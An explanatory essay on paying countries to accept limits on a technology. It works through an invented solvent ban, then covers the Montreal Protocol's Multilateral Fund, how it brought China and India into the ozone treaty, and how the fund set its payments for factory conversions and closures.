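# Compensating countries for the benefits they forgo when a technology is restricted

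## Why a country might be paid to give up a technology

Some international agreements ask countries to stop using, or never build, a technology that would be useful to them. Countries can decline to join, so governments that want the limit sometimes offer them money, equipment or access to something else in exchange for accepting it. Governments have made such offers to limit ozone-depleting chemicals, nuclear weapons programmes, greenhouse gas emissions, oil drilling and forest clearing.

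The idea also appears in discussions of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. AI benefit sharing refers to efforts to widen international access to AI's benefits by sharing resources such as chips, access to systems, or money. In *Governing dual-use technologies*, Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) studied five security agreements and noted that the nuclear and chemical weapons inspectorates help their members with peaceful uses of the technology. They suggest that an AI agreement could attract members the same way. This leaves open how much access a country would want before it accepted a limit.

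### The terms, in one invented country

Veldia, an invented country, has factories that clean metal parts and circuit boards with a cheap solvent. The solvent's vapour drifts across borders and harms people everywhere, and a group of richer countries proposes a treaty to ban it. Veldia's *forgone benefit* is what it would have gained from the solvent had it not accepted the ban. Its *conversion cost* is what it spends on new machines, licences and training to replace the solvent. In this example, the forgone benefit is $8 billion and the conversion cost is $2 billion over the life of the treaty.

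Funds that pay countries to comply often base their payments on *incremental cost*, the extra cost of complying compared with what the country would have spent without the agreement. If Veldia's machines are new and it would have bought nothing, its incremental cost is the full 2. If the machines are worn out and Veldia would have spent 1 replacing them anyway, it is only 1. The incremental cost therefore depends on a *baseline*, an estimate of what Veldia would have done without the agreement. Nobody can check a baseline directly, because once Veldia joins, the alternative never happens.

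A *side payment* is money, technology or access that a country receives so that joining the treaty leaves it no worse off. It usually comes with *conditionality*, which means the payers release it only if Veldia takes, or refrains from, a specified action, such as closing a solvent plant. If Veldia makes so much of the solvent that its refusal would seriously weaken the treaty, it is a *holdout* and can bargain for better terms. States assembling military coalitions have met the same behaviour. In *Buying Allies*, a study of coalitions from the Korean War to the African Union's mission in Somalia, the states most likely to receive payment included those too poor to deploy on their own, those the organisers thought critical, and opportunists who saw a chance to trade.

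### The acceptance condition

Veldia joins if

T + B + S ≥ F + C

where T is the payment, B is Veldia's own gain from the restraint its joining brings about, S is the penalty it avoids by joining, F is the forgone benefit and C is the conversion cost.

B is easy to overstate. If the other countries are going to ban the solvent anyway, Veldia benefits from the cleaner air whether or not it signs, so that gain should not be counted in B. A country can therefore care a good deal about a problem and still refuse to join the agreement, which economists call free riding.

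Let B be 3 and S be 2. Joining costs Veldia 10 and brings it B + S = 5 before any payment, so the minimum payment is 5. Without the penalty, joining would bring Veldia only 3, and the minimum payment would be 7.

| Situation | F + C | B + S | Minimum payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for staying out | 8 + 2 | 3 + 2 | 5 |
| No penalty | 8 + 2 | 3 + 0 | 7 |
| Good substitute, penalty for staying out | 1 + 2 | 3 + 2 | none |

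A payment of 7 leaves Veldia as well off as if nobody had proposed the treaty. With a payment of 5, it still signs because refusing would bring penalties of 2, but it ends up 2 worse off than before the negotiations.

The last row shows what happens if chemists find a *substitute*, another technology that delivers most of the same benefit without the harm. F then counts only what Veldia still loses, so it falls to 1 and Veldia joins without being paid. Veldia would just barely join even without the penalty, since its own gain of 3 equals its costs. This is also why a fund that pays incremental costs can work in one field and fail in another. A payment of 2 covers Veldia's conversion, which is more than Veldia needs once the substitute exists but well short of the 5 it needs while F is 8.

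The payers, in turn, will agree only if T is less than their own gain from Veldia's restraint. If they gain 12, any payment from 5 to just under 12 leaves both sides better off than if Veldia refused, and the two sides have to bargain over the amount. If they gain 4, no payment benefits both sides. Bargaining can fail even when a suitable range exists. *Side-Payments and the Cost of Conflict* reports laboratory experiments in which 30% of responders rejected binding offers, although theory predicts that people will accept such offers even when they strongly favour the proposer. Proposers also offered more equal splits than the theory predicted. Governments may behave differently from laboratory players, but a government that has to defend a treaty at home may also be reluctant to accept the bare minimum.

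### When payments enlarge an agreement

Scott Barrett's *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), the standard book on the strategy of environmental treaties, assumes that states usually care only about their own interests, which means a treaty has to change their incentives to make cooperation worthwhile. Barrett's earlier *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (1999) concludes that payments alone have "virtually no effect" on how much cooperation a self-enforcing treaty can sustain.

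Paying Veldia to join shifts the free-rider problem to the countries that pay. Suppose ten rich countries each gain 1.2 if Veldia joins, 12 in all, and split the price of 5 evenly at 0.5 each. If one drops out, the other nine can still pay Veldia to join, at about 0.56 each, and come out well ahead. The dropout saves 0.5 and still gains 1.2. All ten have this incentive to drop out. Barrett saw the same shift in the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 ozone treaty, where the hard part became getting industrialised countries to pay for developing countries' cuts.

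Barrett argues that payments enlarge an agreement when they are accompanied by a credible penalty. Penalties often lack credibility because a country that cuts off trade hurts itself as well as its target, and a heavier penalty hurts it more. He concludes that cooperation is often hardest where it would do the most good, since only very severe penalties would deter free riding there. The Montreal Protocol avoided this problem with a ban on trade between members and non-members in the controlled chemicals and products containing them. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, explains that members had their own reason to enforce the ban, because without it production could have moved to countries outside the treaty. The threat was enough, and members never had to carry it out.

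Policy Exchange's *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty* (2009) describes how payments and trade bans work together. Paying a developing country's agreed incremental costs leaves it no worse off for joining, and the trade ban leaves it worse off for staying out. For Veldia, that would mean an offer of the full 7, with the penalty of 2 held in reserve. The payment also makes the penalty easier to defend. Barrett doubted that it would be fair to use sanctions alone to stop countries that damage a shared resource but have no interest in protecting it.

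He was much less hopeful about climate change. Producing almost anything releases greenhouse gases, so a trade ban would have to cover whole economies. According to *Prisoners to me, me, me*, a review of his book in Times Higher Education, he also judged large side payments unfeasible for climate change.

### How the prospect of payment can weaken unpaid restraint

Payments can also do harm. Hoel and Schneider (1997) showed in *Incentives to participate in an international environmental agreement* that a country has less reason to commit to restraint if it expects to be paid for restraint while it stays uncommitted.

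In their model every country produces output by emitting pollution and suffers from the total that all countries emit. Signatories choose their emissions for the good of the group, and outsiders emit whatever suits them. Staying outside has a cost, in reputation or in lost trade agreements, and the cost grows as more countries sign. Hoel and Schneider then let the signatories pay each outsider to cut its emissions. The price equals the output that the outsider loses minus its own gain from the lower pollution, which in Veldia's terms is F minus B. (The model has no conversion cost, and an outsider bears the cost of being one whether or not it takes the money.)

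Suppose a signatory considers leaving. In this model, the remaining members would pay it to emit exactly what it emitted as a member. It would make the same cut as before but be paid for it, and it would no longer help pay for other countries' cuts. However, it would bear the cost of being an outsider, and the other countries would cut somewhat less. In all but small groups, the gains from leaving tend to outweigh these losses.

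In their worked example, when there are up to 8 countries, all of them sign whether or not payments are available. With 20 countries, 14 sign without payments and 3 sign with them. With 100 countries, 54 sign without payments and 3 sign with them. The payments do lead countries that haven't signed to cut their emissions, but the loss of signatories outweighs those cuts. If total emissions would be 100 when every country ignores the damage, and the best level for all countries together is 40, they come to about 82 without payments and about 98 with them.

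Hoel and Schneider cautioned against drawing policy conclusions from one example, in which countries decide only once. They expected repeated dealings to raise cooperation both with and without payments, and thought it unlikely that the result would reverse, but they had not proved it. They understated the harm from payments by assuming that the cost of being an outsider is fixed, since a treaty that pays outsiders may well make refusing to join more respectable.

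The result depends on the model's assumption that any country can qualify for the money by declining to commit. A treaty can avoid much of the damage by paying only members, and only those with a trait that a government cannot adopt just to qualify, such as a low national income. The ozone fund, which pays developing countries that have joined, comes close to this.

Other economists reached more optimistic results by assuming that some countries will restrain themselves whatever the rest do. Petrakis and Xepapadeas, in *Environmental Consciousness and Moral Hazard in International Agreements to Protect the Environment*, looked for the conditions under which these countries can pay less concerned ones to join and cover the payments from their own gains. Finus (2004), in *Modesty pays*, objected that assuming committed payers makes success almost trivial and contradicts the idea that a treaty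 must enforce itself. He also pointed to the large backlog of payments under existing protocols, which is hard to reconcile with that assumption.

### Hidden values, inflated baselines and broken promises

Veldia knows better than anyone else what the solvent is worth to it. If it claims that F is 10, its minimum price appears to be 7 instead of 5. Payers who gain 12 may believe the claim and overpay by 2, while those who gain only 6 will walk away, even though a deal could have benefited both sides. *Can money buy peace* (Kim and Kim, 2025) models a bargaining game in which a side payment can itself act as a credible signal and so reduce the information problem. But the game has two players and costless transfers, unlike a treaty among some 190 countries.

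A recipient can also change the facts that determine its payment. Veldia might build two unneeded solvent plants to collect money for closing them. Something similar happened under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, which gave credits for emission cuts in developing countries. Barrett cites Michael Wara's calculation that emitters of HFC-23, a greenhouse gas that is a by-product of making refrigerants, could earn almost twice as much from the credits as from selling the refrigerants. Manufacturers thus had a reason to expand production to earn credits for cutting the by-product. Wara estimated that countries could have phased out the emissions for less than €100 million and saved €4.6 billion in credits.

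Either side could also break the bargain, and no court can compel them to keep it. If Veldia dismantles its plants first, the payers can stop paying, and if they pay first, Veldia can keep its plants. Suppose Veldia thinks there is only an even chance that the payers will keep a promise. A promise of 5 is then worth 2.5 to Veldia, so the payers must promise 10 to get it to sign, whereas a reliable promise of 5 would have been enough.

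Ethan Kapstein, a political scientist at Princeton, compared theories of side payments with the record. He found that both sides are more likely to keep a bargain when the payment is only a small political or economic burden, according to Princeton SPIA's *When do side payments between countries generate positive results*. He thinks a country may need a reason to stay in the bargain each year, so he treats side payments as a continuing flow and expects them to be small. This makes compensation less promising for any technology with a large F.

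Payment in instalments, like the fuel oil that the United States promised North Korea, gives each side something to withhold, but it does not stop a new government from withdrawing from the agreement. In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and close inspection in exchange for relief from sanctions. Wasil and colleagues recount how the United States withdrew in 2018 and reimposed its sanctions. Inspectors confirmed that Iran kept to the limits at first, but it reduced its compliance as the sanctions intensified. Iran could retaliate this way because it still had a programme to expand, whereas a country that has dismantled everything has much less to withhold.

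### Compensation or bribe

Governments also disagree about whether such a payment is owed. If Veldia has a right to use the solvent, the payers are taking something from it and owe it compensation. But if no country has a right to pollute other people's air, they are bribing Veldia to stop doing wrong, and other polluters will expect a bribe too. Policy Exchange notes that developing countries in climate negotiations have responded to calls for limits by saying that they did not cause the build-up of greenhouse gases and cannot let anyone constrain their development.

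Economists sometimes treat the question of which side has the right as secondary. The Coase theorem, named after the economist Ronald Coase, holds that if one side clearly has the right and bargaining costs nothing, the parties will reach an efficient outcome whichever side it is. Who has the right then determines only who pays whom. Barrett replies that no higher authority can enforce a contract between countries. Customary law calls for "equitable utilization" of shared resources but does not define "equitable", so governments must negotiate over the right itself.

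The choice of principle affects how much is paid as well as what the payment is called. Compensation is based on the loss, so Veldia should receive 7 however strong or weak its position. In a bargain the sum depends on power, and by holding out Veldia might get almost all of the 12 that the payers stand to gain. A weaker country with the same costs and benefits, facing a penalty of 7 for refusing, would sign for nothing and end up 7 worse off than if nobody had proposed the treaty.

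## How the ozone treaty brought in China and India

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap, stable chemicals once common in everyday products. Chemists created the first, CFC-12, in 1928, and General Motors used it as a refrigerant. Other companies later used CFCs to propel sprays, blow foam, degrease metal and cool buildings. By the early 1970s, industry was producing nearly 2 billion pounds of CFCs a year, according to *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (Pfluger 2010).

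In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift into the stratosphere and set off a chain reaction that destroys ozone. The ozone layer absorbs ultraviolet radiation, so a thinner layer leads to more skin cancer, more cataracts and lower crop yields. The evidence remained inconclusive for about a decade, until a British survey reported that ozone over Antarctica was falling severely every spring. CFCs last for decades in the air and do the same damage wherever they are released, so no country could protect itself by cutting only its own use.

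### What the 1987 treaty offered

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required industrialised countries to return to their 1986 levels of CFC production and consumption, and then to halve them by 1998–99. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of CFCs per person a year, later known as Article 5 countries, could delay these cuts for ten years. They could use more CFCs in the meantime, as long as they stayed below that limit.

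Under that ceiling, China, with about 1.1 billion people, could have used some 330,000 tonnes a year, more than a third of what the whole world produced in the early 1970s. *Recent Developments in the Montreal Protocol*, a 1992 law journal comment by Talbot, cites an estimate that annual CFC production would more than double if China, India, Brazil and Indonesia joined and made full use of the exemption. Signing them up on the 1987 terms would therefore have done little for the ozone layer in the short run. The industrialised countries had to make the much bigger request that these countries skip CFCs altogether.

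In return, the treaty promised only vague help. Its members agreed to consider developing countries' needs and to cooperate on technical assistance. Talbot found no mention of financial assistance in the text, while Pfluger reads it as providing for subsidies where developing countries needed them. The treaty set up no fund, and Pfluger reports that many developing countries saw the offer as little more than a promise.

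### Why China and India held out

China and India did not sign the ozone treaty at first. Both still used few CFCs. Industrialised countries, with less than a quarter of the world's people, accounted for 88% of consumption. But China and India had more than a third of the world's people, and their demand was growing fast. Fewer than one Chinese family in ten owned a refrigerator, and India's CFC use was rising by 30% a year. By 1989 China had twelve CFC factories and India had four. Their absence from the treaty mattered because their future emissions could cancel out everyone else's cuts.

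China and India stood to suffer from ozone loss too. A spokesman for China's environment agency said that the Chinese, as a fifth of humanity, would suffer the most. He added that China would go on making the chemicals anyway because the call for modernisation was irresistible. In terms of the acceptance condition, China would gain from restraint, but less than it would lose.

At a conference in London in March 1989, China's environment commissioner proposed an international fund. China wanted industrialised countries to pay for all of it and to supply developing countries with the more expensive substitutes free of charge. India also wanted money, but it pressed harder for the technology to make the substitutes. Its officials feared depending on foreign companies for chemicals that India could not make, particularly since some were stopgaps that would themselves have to be phased out within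 a few decades. They also objected in principle to paying for a problem that richer countries had caused.

Nobody knew what a fair payment would be. *The Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund* (Tieszen 2010) gives initial cost estimates of $1.4 billion for China and $1.96 billion for India. *The Costs to Developing Countries* (Markandya 1990), by a consultant to the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), gives a much lower figure. It puts the extra cost of substitutes for all developing countries together at $1.8 billion in present value between 1990 and 2008, or about $150 million a year. Closing CFC plants early would add at most $155 million. The estimates may cover different costs and periods, but a gap this wide shows how hard it was to agree on a baseline. According to UNEP, China and India had still not finished their own cost studies in May 1990.

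### The bargain in London

The members met in London from 27 to 29 June 1990 to tighten the treaty, because new measurements showed that the ozone layer was thinning faster than expected. They agreed to replace the 50% cut in CFCs with a complete phase-out by 2000 and to control more chemicals. The stricter treaty required more of developing countries, which made the question of payment harder to avoid.

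According to UNEP's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990), UNEP executive director Mostafa Tolba told delegates that newly industrialising nations, two of which held over a third of the world's people, needed "incentives to leapfrog the CFC phase". He said there could be no meaningful treaty without full agreement on those incentives. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, said industrialised countries had a duty to help with substitutes and the additional costs. She said Britain would give at least $9 million over three years, rising to $15 million if other major consumers joined.

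The United States had been the main obstacle. In May it still proposed to help through existing institutions with existing money. European governments and Thatcher pressed President Bush to change his position, and his administration announced its support for a new fund on 15 June, less than two weeks before the meeting.

In London, a delegate identified only as representing "a major potential contributor" accepted the fund on condition that it created no new bureaucracy and set no precedent for other negotiations. The delegate was almost certainly American, since Talbot reports that the United States worried about being asked to pay for global warming next. The members added a clause stating that the fund did not prejudge future arrangements on other environmental issues. Most delegates, including Americans, still thought they had set an important precedent.

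The fund began with $160 million for 1991 to 1993, and members could raise it by up to $80 million "when more countries become Parties". The official text does not name the countries, but Talbot ties the extra money to China and India. The amounts fit this account, since China had estimated its costs for the first three years at about $40 million, according to the Los Angeles Times (1990), and India's environment minister, Maneka Gandhi, complained that her country's share was also $40 million. A year later, according to Hansard (1991), the record of the British parliament, the members welcomed China's announcement that it would join and raised the fund to $200 million. In effect, the donors had reserved a side payment for each holdout and released it only when that country joined.

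The London fund was small, at between $53 million and $80 million a year. Markandya had suggested $240–300 million a year for all developing countries, and Gandhi said that refitting Indian industry might cost $600 million. Most developing countries called even the larger fund insignificant and pointed out that taxes on CFCs would raise $8 billion over five years. The donors could answer that the large costs would come only later in the decade, when developing countries had to start cutting CFCs.

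The fiercest argument was over technology. India and China said they would not join for money alone. Delegates from India, Malaysia and elsewhere accused the United States of economic imperialism for making them abandon CFC technology that American companies had sold them, without guaranteeing access to its replacements. One delegation wanted the new technology for free. Another delegate observed that rich countries were ready to legislate against exports of harmful technology but claimed they could not guarantee transfers of safe technology.

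Chris Patten, the British minister who chaired the meeting, defended this position in parliament. According to Hansard (1990), he said that governments could not simply guarantee a transfer because the technology belonged to chemical companies, which had spent heavily on developing it. The industrialised countries refused to waive patents. DuPont, the largest American producer of CFCs, was willing to consider joint ventures, but only if it kept control of the technology and of safety standards and received compensation.

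### What changed in the treaty

The members rewrote Article 10 to create the Multilateral Fund, which would meet "all agreed incremental costs" of Article 5 countries. Contributions to the fund had to come on top of existing aid. Seven Article 5 countries and seven others would run it, and contested votes would need a majority in both groups, so donors could not impose terms alone. A new Article 10A required members to take "every practicable step" to transfer the best available substitutes quickly and on fair and most favourable terms, which fell well short of free transfer.

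Article 5 now linked developing countries' duty to cut to the money and technology they were to receive. The May drafts published with UNEP's *Draft Decisions on the Financial Mechanism* (1990) would have made the duty "subject to" receiving both. The final version is softer, saying that these countries' ability to comply "will depend upon" both. A country that has taken all practicable steps but cannot comply because the help is inadequate may notify the treaty's secretariat. The members then decide what to do at their next meeting, and nobody may start non-compliance proceedings against the country in the meantime. This partly answered the fear that donors would stop paying once the recipients had committed themselves. Recipients were not automatically excused, but they could formally complain before breaching the treaty.

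The trade restrictions had been part of the treaty from the start. The amended Article 4 banned imports of CFCs from non-members from 1990 and exports to them from 1993. Members also had to list products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators, and stop importing them from non-members within a year of the list taking effect. They were to discourage exports of CFC technology to non-members, and to consider by 1994 whether they could ban goods made with CFCs but not containing them. The roughly 60 members accounted for over 90% of the world's production and consumption, so a country that stayed outside would have had few others to trade with.

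### When the two countries joined

At the end of the London meeting, the Chinese and Indian delegations said they would recommend the amended treaty to their governments. China acceded on 14 June 1991 and India on 19 June 1992. Neither country ever signed the treaty. The United Nations' official list of members, *Protocole de Montréal relatif à des substances qui appauvrissent la couche d'ozone*, shows that the period for signing ended in September 1988. After that, a country could join only by acceding, a single step with the same legal effect as signing and ratifying. Later accounts wrongly describe the delegations' statements in London as signatures. Pfluger, for example, writes that China signed in June 1990 and India a day later.

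ECOLEX's *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* entry shows that China accepted the original treaty and the London amendment on the same day, and the United Nations' *Depositary Notification* (1992) shows the same for India. Neither country joined on the 1987 terms alone, although the London amendment took effect only in August 1992, about eleven months after the original treaty became binding on China.

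| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 January 1990 | Members must ban CFC imports from non-members |
| 29 June 1990 | London meeting agrees the fund |
| 14 June 1991 | China accedes |
| 27 May 1992 | List of products containing CFCs takes effect |
| 19 June 1992 | India accedes |
| 1 January 1993 | Members must ban CFC exports to non-members |
| 27 May 1993 | Deadline for banning imports of listed products |

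### Why China moved first

China had begun to open its economy in the late 1970s, and its refrigerator makers earned substantial export revenue. They needed access to markets in member countries and wanted to keep up with new technology. Smaller industries such as foam sold mainly within China, so no foreign customers were pressing them to change. Pfluger reports that the fund's money gave these industries their reason to convert. The government also knew most of the country's CFC users and worked well with them.

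Other groups in China had their own reasons for wanting the country to join. The environment agency was weak and short of resources, and administering the fund's projects would bring it training, staff and authority. Chinese scientists had been interested in the ozone talks since at least 1986. The government also gained prestige by leading the developing countries' side of the negotiation.

India was only starting to liberalise its economy, and its CFC users exported little. About two-thirds of them were small or informal businesses, so scattered that officials did not know how to find them all, let alone convert them. Many barely made a profit and feared bankruptcy. The environment ministry expected the phase-out to be costly and unpopular, and Indian scientists preferred to work on local pollution. A vocal minority of citizens also saw foreign money for ozone protection as a way of shifting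 blame from companies like DuPont to millions of poor users. Pfluger concludes that India joined because no better option offered both aid and protection from trade restrictions. Its reluctance probably explains much of why it joined a year later than China.

### Money, trade restrictions and substitutes

The timing suggests that money persuaded China and India to join. Both had known about the trade restrictions since 1987 and still stayed out. They agreed to recommend joining only when the members created the fund. Pfluger considers side payments the dominant factor for both countries, and Tieszen cites Zhao and Ortolano, who call the fund China's "dominant incentive".

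But the money the donors had put forward cannot have been enough to persuade India. India's share was a fifteenth of what Gandhi said the conversion might cost, and Sharma (1995) reports in *The phase continues* that India had received just over $10 million by mid-1995. The open-ended promise to meet all agreed incremental costs and a say in running the fund were probably worth more to India than the initial allocation.

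Trade restrictions seem to have had more influence on when countries joined. Only six joined in the year before the product list took effect. About 40 joined in the following year, not counting new states that inherited their membership. The export ban began during that year, and the deadline for banning listed products came at the end of it. Another 14 countries joined the year after. The fund had existed since 1991, so its creation does not explain the sharp rise in mid-1992. India joined just over three weeks after the list took effect.

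This is suggestive but not proof. Many of the 40 were small countries that imported their refrigerants and had little bargaining power, so they may have responded to an export ban in a way that China, which had its own factories, did not need to. The London changes also came into force in August 1992, which made the fund more secure. India had few exports to lose, so the restrictions mattered to it mainly because they threatened industries it hoped to build.

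Substitutes for CFCs were still expensive in 1990, so low prices explain less of China and India's decision to join than later accounts suggest. CFC-11, a common refrigerant, cost $0.50 a pound in 1987, while producers expected HFC-134a, a leading substitute, to cost $3 a pound in 1994. Users would also need new equipment. Substitutes mattered because people expected them to work and to become cheaper. A country that gave up CFCs could still have refrigerators, so most of what it stood to lose was the cost of conversion, which someone else could pay. Without that prospect, donors would have had to compensate China for doing without refrigeration, and a $240 million fund would have fallen far short.

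The evidence fits Barrett's view that payments work best alongside a credible penalty. The trade restrictions alone had failed to bring in China and India, and with the fund alone, the two countries might have bargained for years because there was no penalty for staying outside. Since there were only two large holdouts and the two measures overlapped in time, nobody can say exactly how much each contributed.

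### Whether the combination could recur

Pfluger argues that other treaties are unlikely to repeat this success. Negotiators found a workable balance between payments and trade penalties, but for a different problem, a fund might be too expensive or there might be no technology to transfer. The economic stakes were low, since industry replaced one group of chemicals with another and consumers did not care which coolant their refrigerators used. Every country eventually had to phase out the chemicals completely, so governments did not have to argue over permanent shares. The science was also fairly settled by then. Greenhouse gases differ on most of these points, and in 2010 Pfluger saw no equivalent of the ozone fund for carbon emissions.

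But negotiators created much of this favourable combination themselves. In 1987 the treaty had no fund and required only a 50% cut, and substitutes were expensive or untested. The United States opposed a new fund until two weeks before the London meeting. The phase-out also helped produce the substitutes that made it affordable. Several governments told the London meeting that deadlines had encouraged their industries to look for replacements. If governments had waited for Pfluger's conditions in 1987, they might never have started.

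In 2016 the treaty's members used the same model again, agreeing in Kigali, Rwanda, to reduce HFCs. These chemicals replaced many CFCs and do not harm the ozone layer, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. India ratified the Kigali Amendment in September 2021, according to Chronicle India's *Ratification of Kigali Amendment to Montreal Protocol*. The amendment cuts HFCs without eliminating them, so the approach does not require every country to stop using a chemical entirely. It can also work for at least one climate problem. But Kigali relied on an existing fund and on industries that had already changed their chemicals once. Pfluger's point about low stakes also applies to Kigali, because in both cases people could keep their refrigerators.

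## How the ozone fund set its prices and what the money bought

At the London meeting, governments promised to pay developing countries' "agreed incremental costs" and adopted a list of the kinds of cost that would count. They did not set amounts for converting or closing a factory. The fund's committee had to do that case by case, and it reached some of the largest sums by bargaining.

### Who decides

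As agreed in London, Article 5 countries and the other members each hold seven seats on the Multilateral Fund's Executive Committee. Under the rules in the Ozone Secretariat's *Handbook for the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993), the two groups take turns to hold the chair, and members try to reach consensus. If they fail, a decision needs two-thirds of the votes and a majority in each group. When all fourteen members vote, that is at least ten votes, including at least four from each group. Four members of either group can therefore block a decision, such as a payment that donors think too generous or a rule that recipients think too strict.

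The largest recipients can sit on the committee. UNEP lists China as a member for 2025. India chaired the committee when its government announced the payment for closing its CFC plants, according to edie's *India gets $82 million to help get rid of CFCs*.

Recipients have an equal say in how the fund spends its money, but they have less power over its size because they depend on donors for the total. According to the Multilateral Fund, all the treaty's members set the budget every three years, after the treaty's technical advisers, the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP), have estimated the need. But only industrialised countries have to pay. Their shares follow the United Nations scale of contributions, with a ceiling of 22% for any one country, according to TEAP's *Assessment of the Funding Requirement for the Replenishment of the Multilateral Fund* (2026).

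### From country programme to grant

A country that wants money first writes a country programme. The programme sets out how much of each controlled chemical the country makes, imports and uses, which laws and agencies deal with these chemicals, and what the government plans to do, by when and at what cost. China began drafting its programme in 1991 and the committee approved it in March 1993, according to Zhao and Ortolano's *The Chinese Government's Role in Implementing Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (2003).

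The country then prepares projects, usually with one of four agencies: UNEP, the World Bank, the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) and the United Nations Industrial Development Organization. Under the 1993 rules, the committee had to approve any project with agreed incremental costs above $500,000. The agencies could approve smaller ones within a work programme the committee had already accepted. The fund generally gave grants, but it could offer a cheap loan when an investment would pay for itself within a year or two. Only Article 5 countries that were complying with the treaty could receive money.

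The list of eligible costs covers everyone from the chemical's maker to its final user:

| Who bears the cost | What the fund may pay for |
|---|---|
| Makers of the chemical | Converting plants, or building equal capacity for substitutes, including patents, royalties, equipment, retraining and research; higher running costs; imports of substitutes; plants that close early or stand idle |
| Factories that use it | New or converted equipment, patents, retraining and research; higher running costs |
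| Final users | Early replacement or modification of equipment; collecting, recycling and destroying old chemicals; technical help |

Several rules keep the payments close to incremental cost. The committee should pay for the most cost-effective option, subtract any savings the project brings and avoid paying for the same item twice. It covers higher running costs, such as more expensive raw materials, only for a transition period. It also tries not to pay for improvements to firms' products. In 2010 the committee confirmed that the parts of a converted refrigerator or air conditioner should stay largely unchanged unless the conversion required an improvement, according to UNEP's *Report of the Executive Committee of the Multilateral Fund* (2010).

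The committee also sets cost-effectiveness limits, which cap what the fund will pay for each kilogram of a chemical that a project eliminates. The limits differ between industries and are higher for small firms. Suppose a foam factory uses 50 tonnes of CFCs a year. New equipment and training cost $450,000, substitutes add $100,000 during the transition, and the factory saves $50,000 elsewhere, so its incremental cost is $500,000. If a company from an industrialised country owns a fifth of the factory, the eligible cost falls to $400,000, because the fund does not pay for that share. At a hypothetical limit of $7 per kilogram, the grant cannot exceed $350,000, and the owners must pay the rest. The limits encourage firms to choose cheap methods, but they can leave some incremental costs unpaid.

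Cut-off dates deal with the risk that a country will build plants just to collect money for closing them. They mattered again for HCFCs, which replaced many CFCs and do less damage to the ozone layer. In September 2007 governments agreed to phase out HCFCs faster. The committee later offered to pay for replacing one HCFC in imported foam ingredients, and told countries to list the foam makers established before 21 September 2007. It would not pay for quantities that countries left out of their plans.

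### Instalments and checks

At first the fund mostly paid project by project. In 1995 it introduced sector plans, under which a government takes responsibility for a whole industry and receives money each year if the country meets that year's limit. China first used this approach in 1998, for halons, a group of fire-extinguishing chemicals. The government gained control over how to distribute the money, and the fund could judge results by national totals.

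The committee also delays some payments until it has evidence. Its 2010 model agreement for HCFCs scheduled the last instalment after the country's report of its 2013 consumption. Checks on small users are lighter. From 2012, the committee was to select for verification each year only a 20% sample of the countries with a baseline of 360 tonnes or less.

These checks depend heavily on what governments know about their own industries. Zhao and Ortolano found that Chinese industrial ministries had a reason to overstate their sectors' use of the chemicals, because higher use could bring in more money. The environment agency could not check their figures, partly because it had shut local environmental bureaus out of the work until 1997. In 1996, production was 94% above the voluntary target in China's country programme, and consumption was 65% above its target. China met its first binding limit,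 a freeze on CFCs in 1999. But the freeze was set at the average for 1995 to 1997, so any overstatement in those years would have made it easier to meet.

Donors sometimes failed to meet their commitments too. They paid late, and in December 1994 the fund was nearly $10 million short of what it needed for eligible projects. China offered to wait for some of its money so that other countries could be paid. Some observers suspected that donors felt less urgency once developing countries had ratified the treaty. Chinese officials feared the same and pushed to phase out chemicals ahead of the deadlines, while there was still money to pay for it.

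### Paying a factory to close

A refrigerator maker that converts its factory can keep selling refrigerators, but a chemical company that closes its CFC plant loses the business unless it can make something else there. The list of eligible costs allows for this loss under "premature retirement or enforced idleness". Of everything the fund paid for, closures came closest to compensation for a forgone benefit, because the owners were giving up profits and the loss could not be measured by the cost of new equipment.

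India was the second-largest producer of CFCs in 1999, with output of up to 22,588 tonnes. It spent four years negotiating over what closure was worth. Down To Earth's *To fix the hole* (2000) gives the sums, which work out per tonne of 1999 output as follows:

| Position | Total | Per tonne of annual output |
|---|---|---|
| India's original request | $250 million | $11,070 |
| World Bank estimate | $179 million | $7,920 |
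| India's reduced demand | $101 million | $4,470 |
| Agreed payment | $82 million | $3,630 |
| Most that donors had offered | $59 million | $2,610 |

The final sum was less than half the World Bank's estimate. It was within $2 million of the midpoint between India's reduced demand and the donors' offer, so the parties seem to have split the difference rather than calculated a cost.

India's bargaining position had weakened since 1990. It had joined the treaty, the freeze on CFC production had taken effect in July 1999, and it had to end production by 2010 whether or not it reached a deal. Refusing $82 million would have left its companies facing the same deadline with less help. India could still have complained that the assistance was inadequate, but that was a much weaker threat than staying outside the treaty. The World Bank's estimate may also have been too high.

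The donors could also compare India's price with China's. China had agreed to close its CFC production, which Down To Earth puts at 50,000 tonnes a year, for $150 million. That is $3,000 per tonne of annual output, so India got about a fifth more per tonne. At the 1987 price of $0.50 a pound for CFC-11, India's payment equals a little over three years of sales. This is only a rough guide, since Indian prices in 1999 may have been quite different, but it suggests that the companies received more than a token sum.

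India was to receive $12 million at once, $22 million over the next two years and $6 million a year from 2002 to 2009. More than half the money came in those last eight years, while production was falling. The World Bank administered the payments, which depended on India keeping to annual production ceilings. Down To Earth's *CFC phase out* (2000) describes the grant as compensation for the producers' losses. However, the magazine had earlier expected the four companies to spend the money on developing substitutes, so payment for closure was not clearly separate from payment for conversion.

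Closing CFC producers seems to have cost less than converting the firms that used CFCs. UNDP reports that projects worth $829.6 million eliminated 70,321 ODP tonnes a year, or about $11,800 per tonne. (An ODP tonne is a tonne adjusted for how much damage the chemical does to ozone, and for the main CFCs it is about the same as an ordinary tonne.) UNDP's figure covers training and other work as well as factory conversions, and some of the money came from outside the fund. Even so, a threefold difference is plausible, because CFCs were cheap and the firms that used them had to rebuild production lines. A country that gave up CFCs usually had to pay for both closure and conversion.

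### China's second closure payment

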